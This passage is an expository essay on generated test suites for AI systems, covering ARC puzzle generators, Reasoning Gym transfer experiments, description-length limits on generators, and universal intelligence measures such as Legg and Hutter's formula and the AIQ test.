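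The choice greatly affects how well solvers do. Moffitt ran solution programs from BARC, another project, which covers 27% of the training puzzles, on examples from both collections. Their success rate was 100% on his examples and 3.7% on Hodel's. Moffitt attributes the failures to the greater variety in Hodel's collection. Programs that looked like complete solutions apparently relied on features that Hodel chose to vary.

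Moffitt also warns against generators that are narrower than the original puzzle. A program that draws only solid rectangles would have been easier to write, he notes, but a solver that never coloured in a hole could then pass. His check against the original examples catches a generator that leaves out any variation found in them, but not variation that Chollet never happened to include.

The largest of these collections, *ARC-TGI* (Lehmann, Khushbakht and colleagues, 2026), contains 461 generators, of which 215 are based on the original ARC, 66 on its successor ARC-AGI-2 and 180 on a set called ARC-Mini. Language models drafted much of the code, and 40% of the first drafts worked, but people still spent 14 months checking and refining the generators.

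These generators choose the examples within a puzzle together. One puzzle has different rules for objects of 3 by 3 squares and objects of 5 by 5 squares. If the worked examples contained only small objects, a solver could not know what to do with a large one in the test, so the generator always includes both sizes in the worked examples. The CoinRun agents were like a solver who had seen only small objects.

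### More examples or new tasks

Hodel's generators can make at least 4 million examples, but the examples follow only 400 rules. He suggests that such a collection might help test whether a model can solve further examples of a task it has learned, including harder ones. It might also help test whether the model can solve different tasks, which he considers a much more relevant question. More examples from the same 400 generators can help with the first question, but testing the second requires a rule that the model has not practised.

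Further examples of a known task are still useful to a tester. Lehmann and colleagues tested a range of language models on 50 puzzles from each of 200 generators. Qwen3-30B, the best of the open models, solved at least one puzzle from 148 generators, but more than 80% of the puzzles from only 16. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved at least one puzzle from 190 generators, and about half of the puzzles overall. With one puzzle per rule, as in the original ARC, a tester could easily have mistaken a lucky success for mastery of the rule.

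A "new" problem can differ from earlier ones in many ways. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) describes a library of more than 100 generators for language models and groups their settings by what each one changes. Stylistic settings affect names, number formats and wording. Difficulty settings control quantities such as the number of points in a graph or the length of a word. Structural settings alter the problem itself, for example by changing the kinds of constraint or the depth of a proof.

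A common way to refresh a school mathematics question is to turn it into a template and fill in new names and numbers. A question about Anna, who has 12 apples and gives away 5, becomes one about Tariq, who has 31 marbles and gives away 8. A model that had memorised the first answer would fail the second question, so the template detects memorisation. But every question it produces can be solved by subtracting the second number from the first. If the template always mentions the larger number first, a model can also get every answer right by subtracting the smaller number from the larger without reading the story.

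Changing the difficulty can reveal more. Stojanovski and colleagues tested o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025, on easy and hard settings of the same generators. Its accuracy was 71.9 percentage points lower on the hard setting for code and 33.8 points lower for graphs. They suspect that models were applying solution templates rather than reasoning robustly, though a system that understood the method but made occasional slips would also fail on hard problems.

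### Training inside a family and testing outside it

According to the regress argument, a high score shows mastery of one family of tasks and is no evidence of anything else. Developers now train language models on tasks from generators, so researchers can check how a model's improvement on one family affects its performance on other tasks.

Stojanovski and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, with reinforcement learning on one category of generators at a time. They first tested it on tasks from the same category that it hadn't practised. Accuracy rose by 11.7 percentage points in algebra, to 16.7%, and by 6.3 points in arithmetic, to 96.0%. In games it rose from zero to 3.3%, only one or two more right answers on a set of 50 problems.

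Some of the gains in other categories were much larger. Training on algorithmic tasks raised accuracy in algebra from 23.8% to 52.9% and in geometry from 0.8% to 23.2%. Even training on games, which the model never played well, raised its accuracy in algebra to 45.6%. But transfer was negative on ARC-style puzzles, where accuracy fell from 6.5% to 4.2% after training on algebra and to 4.3% after training on games.

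Games seem unlikely to have taught the model that much algebra. Some of the gain may have come from learning to format its answers. Stojanovski and colleagues attribute part of the rapid early improvement in training to formatting, which earned a separate reward. Their tests count only correct answers, but an answer is more likely to be marked correct if it is in the format the scoring program was written to read.

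Tests on outside benchmarks are less open to this doubt. Training on the library's algebra, arithmetic and geometry generators raised the Qwen model's score on MATH, a set of hand-written competition problems, from 48.5% to 58.2%. After the same training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model of about the same size, improved only from 45.1% to 46.2%, which could be chance. On GSM8K, both models gained half a point, well within the margin of error.

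All of those generators were mathematical, so improvement on other mathematics is not very surprising. Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*. They further trained a model with 7 billion parameters on four kinds of logic puzzle, with no mathematics, and tested it on 100 difficult olympiad problems from the OlymMATH-Hard benchmark, allowing 32 attempts at each. The share of problems with at least one correct attempt rose from 16% to 36%.

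The first 7 of those 20 points came before any reinforcement learning, when the model learned to imitate a stronger model's correct solutions to the puzzles. It may have picked up the stronger model's habits of checking and backtracking as well as the puzzle rules. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the puzzles added 6 points, and a version with a bonus for unusual correct solutions added 13. With only 100 problems, each step is a handful of answers, but the total gain is large enough to take seriously.

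The experiment also shows how practice within a family can narrow a solver. During ordinary reinforcement learning, the model solved more of the puzzles but guessed tentatively and backtracked at least 95% less on them, because it had less need to explore once it could recognise the right approach. It also guessed about 70% less and backtracked about 80% less on the olympiad problems, where it could not rely on recognising the approach. The bonus for unusual solutions restored some of the guessing and backtracking, which probably explains why it helped.

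Other puzzle experiments had similarly mixed results. In *LogicPuzzleRL*, a 2025 paper on training with logic games, a model became nearly perfect at the games and improved by an average of 8.22% on mathematics benchmarks. It improved most on problems of medium difficulty and showed no gain or a slight loss on the easiest and hardest. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) describes training on Knights and Knaves, puzzles in which some people always lie and the rest always tell the truth. One model reached 99% on these puzzles, and another improved on mathematics. But in the same set of experiments, a model's score on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic, fell from 24.35 to 2.47. The paper suggests that the model had overfitted to a data format that, like the position of the coin, never changed during training.

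Results outside the family have been weaker with ARC puzzles. Lehmann and colleagues trained three models on puzzles from 200 of their generators and tested them on fresh puzzles from the same generators. Phi-4 improved from 8% to 16% and Llama-3.1-8B from 6% to 17%, but Qwen3-8B fell from 9% to 6%. On the public ARC evaluation puzzles, which follow other rules, their percentages imply scores of about 8% for Phi-4 and 5% for Llama, compared with roughly 3% for each model after training on the original ARC training set. Extra examples of known rules seem to have helped a little with unknown ones, but without the untrained models' scores on these puzzles, it is unclear how much either kind of training added.

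### What a score is worth outside the family

A high score on one family of tasks can be evidence of other abilities. For example, practice on logic puzzles can make a model better at olympiad mathematics. Where that happens, the family must share something with the outside tasks, such as the need to check each step, even though its designers fixed every rule.

However, the score inside the family is a poor guide to how much carries over. Near-perfect play at logic games accompanied a gain of about 8% in mathematics, and training on puzzles made one model lose nine tenths of its score on another number game. Nobody could have predicted either result from the puzzle scores alone. The experimenters found both by testing the models on tasks from other sources.

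A language model also starts with knowledge from its earlier training. Maniparambil and colleagues deliberately chose a model that had already learned mathematics, and they interpret the gain as better use of what it knew. The puzzles didn't have to contain any mathematics. The CoinRun agents, by contrast, learned everything they knew about coins from levels in which the coin was always at the far right, so they had no other knowledge to correct the impression those levels gave.

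Outside tests may also become harder to find. *GlyphBench* (2026), a collection of games for training language models, uses Reasoning Gym to measure whether skills carry over to other kinds of reasoning. But Stojanovski and colleagues built Reasoning Gym for training, and developers have plenty of similar material. *TRON* (2026) adds 520 generators of visual problems, and *Reasoning Core* (2026) compares broad collections of generators as training data. A generator used as an outside test for one model can already be in another model's training data, and only the developers may know whether it is.

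## What a finite description does and does not limit

CoinRun's coin stayed at the far right because of one design decision, which a programmer could reverse with a line of code. According to the more general regress argument, every generator is limited because it is finite, whatever code it contains. The theory of description length provides a way to check this claim, and the result differs for range, information and learning.

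### A short program with an unlimited range

Computers store every program as a string of 0s and 1s. A loop of a few lines can print all such strings, shortest first: 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and so on. The list includes every possible program, and therefore every test generator. If the loop passes each string to the reference machine to run as a task, it becomes a universal generator, whose range includes every task that can be written as a computer program. So a finite description, even a very short one, puts no bound on a generator's range.

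A generator with a seed can do the same. It tosses a coin to decide whether to stop, and if it doesn't stop, it tosses again for the next digit. It produces any given string of n digits with probability 2⁻⁽²ⁿ⁺¹⁾. The 8,000-bit maze program is therefore in its range, but the probability is 1 in 2¹⁶⁰⁰¹, so no tester will ever see it.

Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016) discuss lists of this kind in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence*. Under their simplest definition, a system is open-ended if every state it reaches is eventually followed by a more complex one. The loop qualifies because it never stops printing new strings, and only finitely many strings fall below any given description length. They regard this as trivial and propose a stricter definition that requires complexity to keep rising without ever falling back much.

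### How slowly information accumulates

A task can't contain more information than its generator together with the number that gives its place in the sequence. Suppose a generator G uses no seed and prints its tasks one after another. Anybody who has G and the number t can recover the t-th task by running G and stopping there. That recipe is a description of the task, so if K(x) stands for the description length of x,

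K(task t) ≤ K(G) + K(t) + c.

The constant c covers the instruction to run G and stop at task t. It depends on the reference machine but not on G or t. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues give the same inequality for any computable system that changes step by step, and point out that the number t becomes the main source of complexity as time passes.

That source is very weak. Writing t in binary takes about log₂ t bits, plus a few more to mark where the number ends. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, uses a code that needs at most log₂ t + 2 log₂ log₂ t + 1 bits, which is about 30 for t = 1,000,000. The millionth task of an 8,000-bit generator can therefore be described in at most 8,030 bits, plus the constant.

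Leaving the constant aside, the task at position t can have 1,000 bits more than the generator only if K(t) is at least 1,000, which with Legg's code requires log₂ t to be about 979 or more. A tester would therefore have to wait until at least roughly position 2⁹⁷⁹, or 2¹⁰⁰⁰ if we ignore the smaller terms. A generator that had produced a billion tasks every second since the Big Bang would be at about position 2⁸⁸, and its tasks so far could have only about 100 bits more than the generator.

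A task can come late in a generator's output and still be hardly more complex than the generator. This is true of the task at position 2¹⁰⁰⁰, for example, because the number 2¹⁰⁰⁰ has a very short description. Only a position with no short description can add much complexity.

None of this conflicts with the loop that prints every program. The loop reaches every program of 10,000 bits, but most of them are at positions in its output that take about 10,000 bits to write down. Selecting such a program by its position therefore usually takes about as much information as typing it in.

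The same inequality makes the last step of the regress argument exact. Suppose a program I repeatedly improves a generator, starting from G₀. After t rounds, the generator's description length is at most K(I) + K(G₀) + K(t) + c, so a million rounds can add only about 30 bits to the description lengths of the improver and the original generator. The improvements may still be large, because description length doesn't count computing time. By the same measure, the endgames of chess add almost nothing to its rules, because a short program could work them out given enough time.

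### Adaptive procedures

An adaptive procedure also draws on the system it tests. If the tested system A makes no random choices, anyone with copies of both programs can replay the whole test, so the bound becomes

K(task t) ≤ K(G) + K(A) + K(t) + c.

A language model with 3 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 48 billion bits, six million times as many as the maze program. That leaves a lot of room for new information. If a system makes random choices, its random bits add to that room.

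However, the generator usually receives only a record of results. If each result is a pass or a failure, n results can add at most about n bits. From a model's results on 1,000 tasks, the generator therefore gets at most about 1,000 bits, a tiny fraction of the model's 48 billion.

It also matters where the tested system got its information. A language model was trained on a great deal of human writing, and its pattern of failures might pass on some of that information. A system that starts from random settings and trains only on the generator's own tasks has no such source. Its learning program, the generator, the random bits and the amount of training are enough to describe it. Combining this system with the generator therefore produces a larger closed program, and the bound barely changes, except for the random bits.

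### Structure and noise

A random seed s raises the limit to K(G) plus the length of s, plus smaller terms, so a 1,000-bit seed allows 1,000 extra bits even in the first task. If different seeds always produce different tasks, most of those tasks need close to 1,000 bits or more to describe, by the counting argument that applies to coin tosses.

A designer could print a pattern of 1,000 random dots behind every question. Each question would then have a much longer description but be no harder.

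Moshe Koppel's measure of sophistication splits an object's description into a program, which holds the structure, and an input to that program, which holds the rest. The object's sophistication is the length of the shortest program among all such two-part descriptions whose total length is within a chosen margin of the shortest possible. The program has to finish on every input, because otherwise one could always choose a universal machine as the program and put everything else into the input.

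A short program can generate a million alternating digits. Describing a million coin tosses takes a short program that copies its input, plus a million bits of input. Both strings therefore have very low sophistication, although their description lengths differ by about a million bits.

For a typical task from a seeded generator, the generator is the program and the seed is its input. The seed adds noise, but the complexity of the task's structure stays at about K(G) or below. A seed might encode a new rule by chance, but the probability of getting any particular 1,000-bit rule this way is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

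Hernández-Orozco and colleagues prove a similar result for generators without seeds. If a program produces an endless sequence of different objects, then at infinitely many positions the object's sophistication is at most about K(G), plus a term that grows like the logarithm of the logarithm of the position. At a position with no short description, the position number plays the same role as a random seed. If complexity is measured by sophistication, a generator that issues different tasks on a schedule can therefore never be open-ended in the strict sense.

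Their main theorem concerns systems that keep adapting to a changing environment. Such a system can be strictly open-ended only if no program can compute when its adapted states occur. They give one example, based on a model of evolution by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. Nobody could run it, because each step requires solving the halting problem, which is the problem of deciding in general whether a program will ever stop.

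This is probably the best mathematical support for the regress argument, but it has weaknesses. The margin in the proof is more than twice the length of the generator, and Hernández-Orozco and colleagues acknowledge that a small change in the margin can make a large difference to sophistication. They obtain much the same bound for a variant that counts the margin as a penalty. They also conjecture that similar limits hold for every suitable measure of complexity, but report a possible counterexample in logical depth, Charles Bennett's measure of how long an object takes to compute from a nearly shortest description. Bennett's procedure for producing strings with high logical depth appears to contradict the conjecture. Unlike sophistication, logical depth takes computing time into account.

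### Observers with limited time

Computation time does matter for finite solvers. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) illustrates the difficulty with AlphaZero, which learned to play chess at a superhuman level from the rules alone. The rules and the learning method have short descriptions, so by description length AlphaZero learned almost nothing, yet its neural network stores megabytes of information about how to play.

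Their alternative measure starts from all the programs that can assign probabilities to some data X within a time limit T. From these it selects the program P that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program and the second term is the average number of bits still needed to specify the data once one has the program. The length of the winning program is the epiplexity of the data, the structure that an observer can extract in the time allowed. The second term measures what still looks random to that observer.

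To an observer with limited computing time, a program's output can contain far more randomness than its input. A strong pseudorandom generator stretches a short seed into a long string that no fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. Finzi and colleagues prove that such an observer would find almost every bit of the string unpredictable and almost no structure in it. The proof assumes that such generators exist, which cryptographers generally believe but nobody has proved.

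Programs can produce structure too. Finzi and colleagues show this with cellular automata, rows of cells that are each either 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so eight bits are enough to pick one. The researchers trained language models to predict what a random row of 64 cells would become after 48 steps. Under rule 15 the models learned to do this almost at once, and under rule 30 they made no progress. Under rule 54 they improved slowly and kept improving as the researchers used more computing power, which indicates a large amount of learnable structure.

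The three generators in this experiment are nearly identical programs, but the output of one is trivial, the output of another is hopeless to learn, and the output of the third is in between and worth learning. A generator's length is evidently a poor guide to how much a solver with limited time can learn from it.

The order of the material also matters. In another experiment, models were trained on records of the same chess games in two different orders. When each record listed the moves and then the final position, a model could work out the position by following the moves. When the position came first, the model had to infer how the players might have reached it. This second version was harder to predict and, by Finzi and colleagues' estimate, the models learned more structure from it, though the difference disappeared when they had little computing power. Test designers use a similar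 asymmetry when they choose an answer first and build the problem around it.

So an unlimited observer finds no structure beyond what was already in the program, but a limited one can. Finzi and colleagues even claim that a model can learn more than is contained in the process that generated its data. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, in which a few simple rules on a grid produce recognisable objects that move and interact. An observer without time to simulate every cell does better to learn about the objects.

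The researchers can only estimate epiplexity, by training neural networks, and their quicker method typically gives figures several times higher than their more rigorous one. They have proved that the epiplexity of some data grows without limit as the amount of data increases, but the proof guarantees only logarithmic growth. They also stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee that what a model learns will help with any particular new task. Even so, the measure might help designers look for tasks that a model can learn something from. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) describes how an approximation of epiplexity can serve as a training objective.

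*Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies the idea to simulated market crises and notes that a learner given the simulator's source code can have little structure left to discover. The same is true of a developer who has a test generator's code.

### The task that is always missing

One limit in principle remains, and it applies to tasks that can go on forever, such as a simulated world where the solver acts and the world responds, turn after turn. Such a task is sound if it always responds in a finite time, whatever the solver does. An unsound task may calculate endlessly and leave the solver waiting. The loop that prints every program produces many unsound tasks, and no program can list all the sound tasks and nothing else.

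It could not. Suppose someone has a program L that lists the sound tasks as T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, and suppose for simplicity that every response is 0 or 1. Now write a new task, D. At turn n, D runs L until it gets Tₙ, feeds Tₙ the solver's actions so far, looks at what Tₙ would respond at turn n, and returns the opposite. The first three turns might look like this:

| Task | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
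|---|---|---|---|
| T₁ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| T₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| T₃ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 |

D differs from each Tₙ at turn n, so L leaves it out. D is also sound, because L eventually produces each Tₙ and Tₙ always responds. D consists of L and a few extra lines, so it is hardly more complex than L.

Putting D at the head of the list does not make the list complete, because the program that prints the new list has a missing task of its own, constructed in the same way. A program that keeps adding missing tasks forever is still a single program with a single list, so the construction applies to that list as well. No program can therefore list every sound task without also listing some that hang. A designer can still have a list that includes every sound task along with some that hang, or a list of only sound tasks that leaves some out.

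This limit does not apply to ordinary tests. A written question with an answer key is a pair of finite texts, and a loop can list all such pairs, including those with wrong answers in the key. These tests have no endless series of turns for D to use. The mazes, the linear programs and the ARC puzzles are all of this kind.

A time limit has the same effect on interactive tasks. If a tester allows each task a million computing steps per turn and substitutes a blank response when time runs out, every program counts as sound and the loop can list them all. D is no longer a counterexample, because it has to run L and another task before it can respond, which will eventually take more than a million steps.

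### Lucas, Good and the last word

The philosopher J. R. Lucas used a very similar regress to argue that minds are not machines. *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (Lucas, 1961) begins with Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system capable of simple arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. He argued that a machine following definite rules corresponds to such a system, so there is a truth, called its Gödel formula, that the machine can't produce but a person can recognise. An engineer can build a second machine that produces this formula, but the second machine has its own Gödel formula.

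Lucas anticipated the reply that a machine could carry out Gödel's procedure itself. He imagined a machine with a "Goedelizing operator", which adds one Gödel formula after another without end. He answered that even an infinite set of additions has to come from "some finite rule or specification", that a mind can take this rule into account, and that the enlarged system still leaves a truth unproved. He thought random choices would not help the machine either, because it could only choose between steps that its rules allowed. This is close to the last step of the regress argument, with generators in place of machines and tasks in place of truths.

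In *Human and Machine Logic* (2003, a reprint of a 1967 article), the mathematician I. J. Good called the human's victory hollow because a second computer running Gödel's construction could do the human's job. He wrote that it was useless to object that any program can be improved, because the process of improvement can presumably be programmed too, and certainly can if the objector describes it. A program can also continue after adding an infinite series of formulas by treating the whole series as one step and starting again, which mathematicians call transfinite counting. Good thought the dispute came down to whether a program could count in this way as far as any person can, and he believed it could.

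Lucas accepted that each side could always outdo the other, and that a game of one-upmanship would therefore end in a draw. But in *Human and Machine Logic: A Rejoinder* (2003) he explained that he had proposed a matching game. His opponent has to name one machine equal to one particular person, and whichever machine he names, the person can do something it can't.

For generators of endless tasks, Lucas and Good are both right. Every generator restricted to sound tasks leaves one out, and for every task left out there is another generator that includes it. Someone who demands a single generator that will always be complete can therefore reject any candidate by pointing to a task it omits. A tester seldom needs such a generator. The next version of the test only has to contain something that current systems haven't mastered, and Good's argument allows for that.

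Lucas's conclusion about minds is much more doubtful, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* records numerous objections to it. One of them also applies to tests. A person can tell that a Gödel formula is true only by knowing that the system is consistent, which the system can't prove about itself. Lucas replied that we are entitled to assume our own consistency. Similarly, anyone who wants to use D has to know that every task on L's list is sound, because if T₇ hangs at turn 7, D will too. A human designer has no obvious advantage over a program in checking this.

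### How many tasks an ideal learner would need

According to the regress argument, a system can learn a generator's structure by studying enough of its tasks. Ray Solomonoff, who developed the theory of ideal prediction, proved a bound on how much there is to learn. Suppose the generator prints its tasks and their answers as one long stream of binary digits, and a predictor gives the probability that each digit will be 1 before seeing it. Let μ stand for the true probabilities, which come from the generator's program and its random seeds. Solomonoff's predictor, M, mixes the predictions of every possible program and gives more weight to shorter ones. The squared differences between its probabilities and the true ones, added up over the whole endless stream, have an expected total of at most

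K(μ) ln 2 / 2.

The proof uses the weight M gives the true source in its mixture, which is about 2⁻ᴷ⁽μ⁾. The probability M assigns to any stretch of digits is therefore at least 2⁻ᴷ⁽μ⁾ times the true probability. If we score predictions by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual digits, M falls behind the true source by at most K(μ) bits in total, or K(μ) ln 2 in natural logarithms. For a single binary digit, the squared error is at most half M's expected shortfall in natural logarithms, which gives the bound.

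The maze program is about 8,000 bits long, so its total is at most 8,000 × 0.693 / 2, or about 2,770. This bound does not grow with the number of mazes. M learns how often walls occur and everything that the program determines, such as the position of the exit, but it never learns to guess which squares will be walls, because the seed determines that.

For a generator of yes-or-no questions, the bound on the logarithmic score also limits the expected number of wrong answers, provided that each question determines its answer and M sees the answer afterwards. M loses at least one bit whenever it gives the right answer a probability of one half or less, and its expected total loss is at most K(μ) bits. With an 8,000-bit generator, M's expected number of wrong answers is therefore at most 8,000, even if the questions never end.

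Nobody can build this predictor, because calculating its mixture exactly would require knowing what every possible program will eventually print, which no program can work out in general. Legg calls this the theory's critical flaw. Real learners can need many more examples than the predictor would, as the agents that Cobbe and colleagues trained on random mazes did. The factoring generator shows how wide the gap can be. Its program is so short that M would soon be factoring the products, but only because M has unlimited computing time. The bound is therefore little help in estimating how long a test will stay useful for a real solver.

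Acting also differs from predicting, because an agent sees only the results of what it does and may do something it cannot undo, while a predictor sees the next digit whatever it guesses. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, studied AIXI, an ideal agent that extends Solomonoff's method from prediction to action. He found that AIXI can misbehave drastically if its initial weights on the possible environments are unlucky. He also showed that every way of behaving is Pareto optimal across all computable environments, meaning that no other way does at least as well in all of them and better in some. Other agents have better guarantees. One that Leike analysed, based on Thompson sampling, approaches the best possible performance, but his bound on the reward it loses along the way assumes that it can recover from its mistakes. So there is no equivalent of the figure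 of 2,770 for an agent that has to learn by acting in a simulated world.

### The same limit applies to solvers

The regress argument treats a generator's finite description as a weakness, but the system taking the test has a finite description too. Legg proved that every computable predictor gets every digit wrong on some sequence that is no more complex than the predictor, up to a constant. His proof constructs this sequence with the same method used for the missing task, repeatedly running the predictor and adding the opposite of the predicted digit. Allowing the predictor to give probabilities doesn't help, because the next digit can always be the one to which it assigns the lower probability, and it then does no better than random guessing.

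No simple predictor can be very powerful. Legg showed that a predictor able to learn every sequence that can be described in n bits or fewer must itself take at least about n bits to describe, and that slightly more than n bits is enough. The lower bound holds even with unlimited time and data, so more training does not remove it.

A long description doesn't guarantee a hard task. A sequence of a million coin tosses followed by endless zeros has a description length of about a million bits, but a predictor that always predicts 0 makes no mistakes after the coin tosses end. Legg proved that there are also sequences at every level of complexity that only a predictor of about the same complexity can learn. The idea that a longer generator takes more work to learn therefore holds for some long generators and fails badly for others, including any whose length comes from a stored list of random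 numbers.

For any system that takes tests, then, some generator of about the same description length would defeat it. For the language model with 3 billion parameters, that generator would consist of the model's own 48 billion bits and a few lines of code to reverse its predictions. It would be useless for comparing systems, because its tasks depend on one model's errors, and a slightly different model might solve them easily.

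## Generators that cover every computable task

One reply to the regress argument is that a short loop can list every program, so a test can draw its tasks from that list without a designer deciding which to leave out. Researchers have been trying to build such tests since the 1990s. Their designers still have to decide how often each task should appear, because nobody can draw evenly from an infinite list.

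### Legg and Hutter's measure

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) collects informal definitions of intelligence, condenses them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turns that into a formula. In the formula, an environment sends the agent an observation and a reward each turn, and the agent responds with an action. For example, an environment might toss two coins each turn and pay the agent a dollar for guessing the number of heads. The agent can learn the goal from the rewards, so nobody has to explain it.

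The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2⁻ᴷ⁽μ⁾ · V(π, μ).

The sum runs over every computable environment μ whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's total reward in that environment, averaged over any randomness in the agent or the environment. K(μ) is the environment's description length, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum. An environment that takes 30 bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 20, even if the 30-bit environment is so easy that it gives the full reward whatever the agent does.

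Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. On an intelligence test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, and its fifth value is 58. We consider 10 the intelligent answer because the rule behind it is simpler. An agent that favors simple rules will do well on average if simple environments carry more weight.

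Some agents can be compared without calculating their scores. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess, would score very low, since chess is one environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter argue that a crude learner would score higher. The learner in their example keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation, and takes that action nine times out of ten. The ideal agent AIXI has the highest score.

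The score is uncomputable because K is, and Legg and Hutter present their formula as a definition, not a test. The formula includes every computable environment, so the objection that a generator's range leaves tasks out doesn't apply to it. But because the weights add up to at most 1, some finite set of environments accounts for 99% of an agent's score, and the same is true of any other percentage below 100.

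### The C-test and the 2011 prototype

Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado's C-test, which Chollet criticised for having a single master program, is older and simpler than this formula. *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales* (Insa Cabrera, 2011) explains that the solver sees a sequence of letters and must predict the next one, and that the difficulty of each question depends on the complexity of the sequence.

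Measuring that complexity takes a lot of computation. Leonid Levin's computable substitute for description length adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so a program that runs forever can never count as the shortest. Finding the shortest program still requires a search. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, report that finding the complexity of a 15-symbol program for the C-test meant running more than 2 trillion programs, even though the C-test's reference machine has just three registers that each hold one symbol. They also object that the C-test is incomplete as a test of intelligence because the solver only predicts and never has to explore.

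Hernández-Orallo later designed a class of environments for agents that act, which was meant to be Turing-complete, or able to express anything a computer can compute. Insa Cabrera, whose thesis he supervised, tried out a prototype. The agent moves between a few connected cells, which it shares with two characters called Good and Evil. Good leaves a positive reward in its cell at every step, Evil leaves a negative one, and the agent collects whatever it finds. In the prototype, Good and Evil repeat a fixed pattern of moves, such as 203210200, where each digit is an action, rather than running arbitrary programs. This makes the prototype much narrower than the class it was supposed to represent.

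The experiments mainly tested Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table of the reward to expect from each action in each situation. Insa Cabrera first compared it with three fixed strategies in a single environment of eight cells, for 10,000 steps. Rewards ran from −1 to 1. An agent that moved at random averaged about 0, and one that followed Good whenever it saw Good nearby averaged about 0.5. Q-learning slowly climbed to about 0.63. An "oracle" that knew where Good and Evil would move next reached 0.83. Q-learning also overtook the follower when he averaged results over randomly generated environments with 3, 6 and 9 cells.

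Insa Cabrera tuned Q-learning for these experiments by trying 400 combinations of its two settings, each in 1,000 sessions on environments of the same types, and keeping the combination that did best. A developer can prepare in a similar way for any test with a public generator.

The project also tested people, who saw coloured squares with neutral symbols for the characters so that the pictures would not reveal which one was Evil. According to Legg and Veness, the people did no better than Q-learning. They suspect this was because the environments had a simple random structure, which suits an algorithm better than a person. That seems likely, as few people would enjoy memorising a long sequence of arbitrary moves. Most of us would call a person more intelligent than a table of expected rewards, so the prototype evidently missed some part of intelligence. But it sampled only a small family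 of environments, so its result is weak evidence against tests that sample all environments.

### Sampling random programs

Legg and Veness turned the 2007 definition into a test that an ordinary computer can run, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). The sampler generates random bits until they form a complete program, then runs that program as an environment. A program of n bits comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so short programs appear more often and the method doesn't have to calculate description lengths to weight them. The agent's score is its average reward over the sample.

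The reference machine runs BF, a language with eight symbols. Two move a pointer along a tape of memory cells, two add or subtract 1 in the current cell, two read input and write output, and two mark the beginning and end of a loop. Legg and Veness added a ninth, which writes a random symbol. On every turn, the program receives the agent's recent actions as input. The first symbol it writes is the reward, scaled to between −100 and 100, and the next is the observation.

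Some random programs never respond, so the test discards any that needs more than 1,000 computing steps in a turn. About 90% of programs stay within the limit. The test also discards programs that lack a read instruction or a write instruction, and removes pointless code such as a plus followed by a minus. One bit in every program determines whether the sign of all its rewards is reversed, so an agent that acts at random has an expected score of zero.

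AIQ therefore covers every task that a BF program can generate within the time limit, and raising that limit made no measurable difference to the results. A sample of 10,000 programs has only about a 1 in 100 million chance of including a particular 40-bit program, but long programs are common as a group. More than 60% of the programs had more than ten symbols. Legg and Veness inspected programs of about 30 symbols and found many of them incomprehensible.

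They compared six agents. Over runs of 100,000 turns, these ranked as follows, from lowest to highest:

| Agent | How it chooses actions |
|---|---|
| Random | At random |
| Freq | Usually takes the action with the best average reward, ignoring observations |
| Q(0) | Simple Q-learning |
| Q(λ) | A more general form of Q-learning |
| HLQ(λ) | Similar to Q(λ), but adjusts its own learning rate |
| MC-AIXI | Approximates AIXI by learning a model of the environment and simulating possible futures |

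The Random agent scored zero, as intended. In shorter runs the other five agents kept their order, but MC-AIXI lost its lead, apparently because its more complex model takes longer to learn. MC-AIXI's score rose consistently when it could simulate more futures before each move. Letting it learn larger models helped only up to a point.

Legg and Veness had expected this order, and they count it in the test's favour. It is only mild support, because Legg had helped to develop HLQ(λ) and Veness had helped to develop MC-AIXI, the two best agents. The ranking does show that random programs contain enough regularity to separate better learners from worse ones, when the test could easily have turned out to be mostly noise.

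### Compressing sequences

A more recent test based on description length, *The KoLMogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), asks a language model to compress a sequence of numbers by writing the shortest program that prints it. The tester runs the program to verify that it prints the sequence. Yoran, Zheng and colleagues say that the supply of problems is essentially infinite and that the test can never saturate, since no algorithm can compute the length of the shortest program for every sequence.

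Some of their sequences come from speech recordings, Wikipedia and the human genome rather than from a generator. Others come from a generator that writes random programs in a small, purpose-built language, with functions that count upwards, repeat, reverse, interleave or join lists of numbers. The designers wanted every sequence to have some chance of appearing, with shorter programs more likely. A universal generator has the same aims, but their language has no recursion, so it can't express every computation, and they capped the size of its programs.

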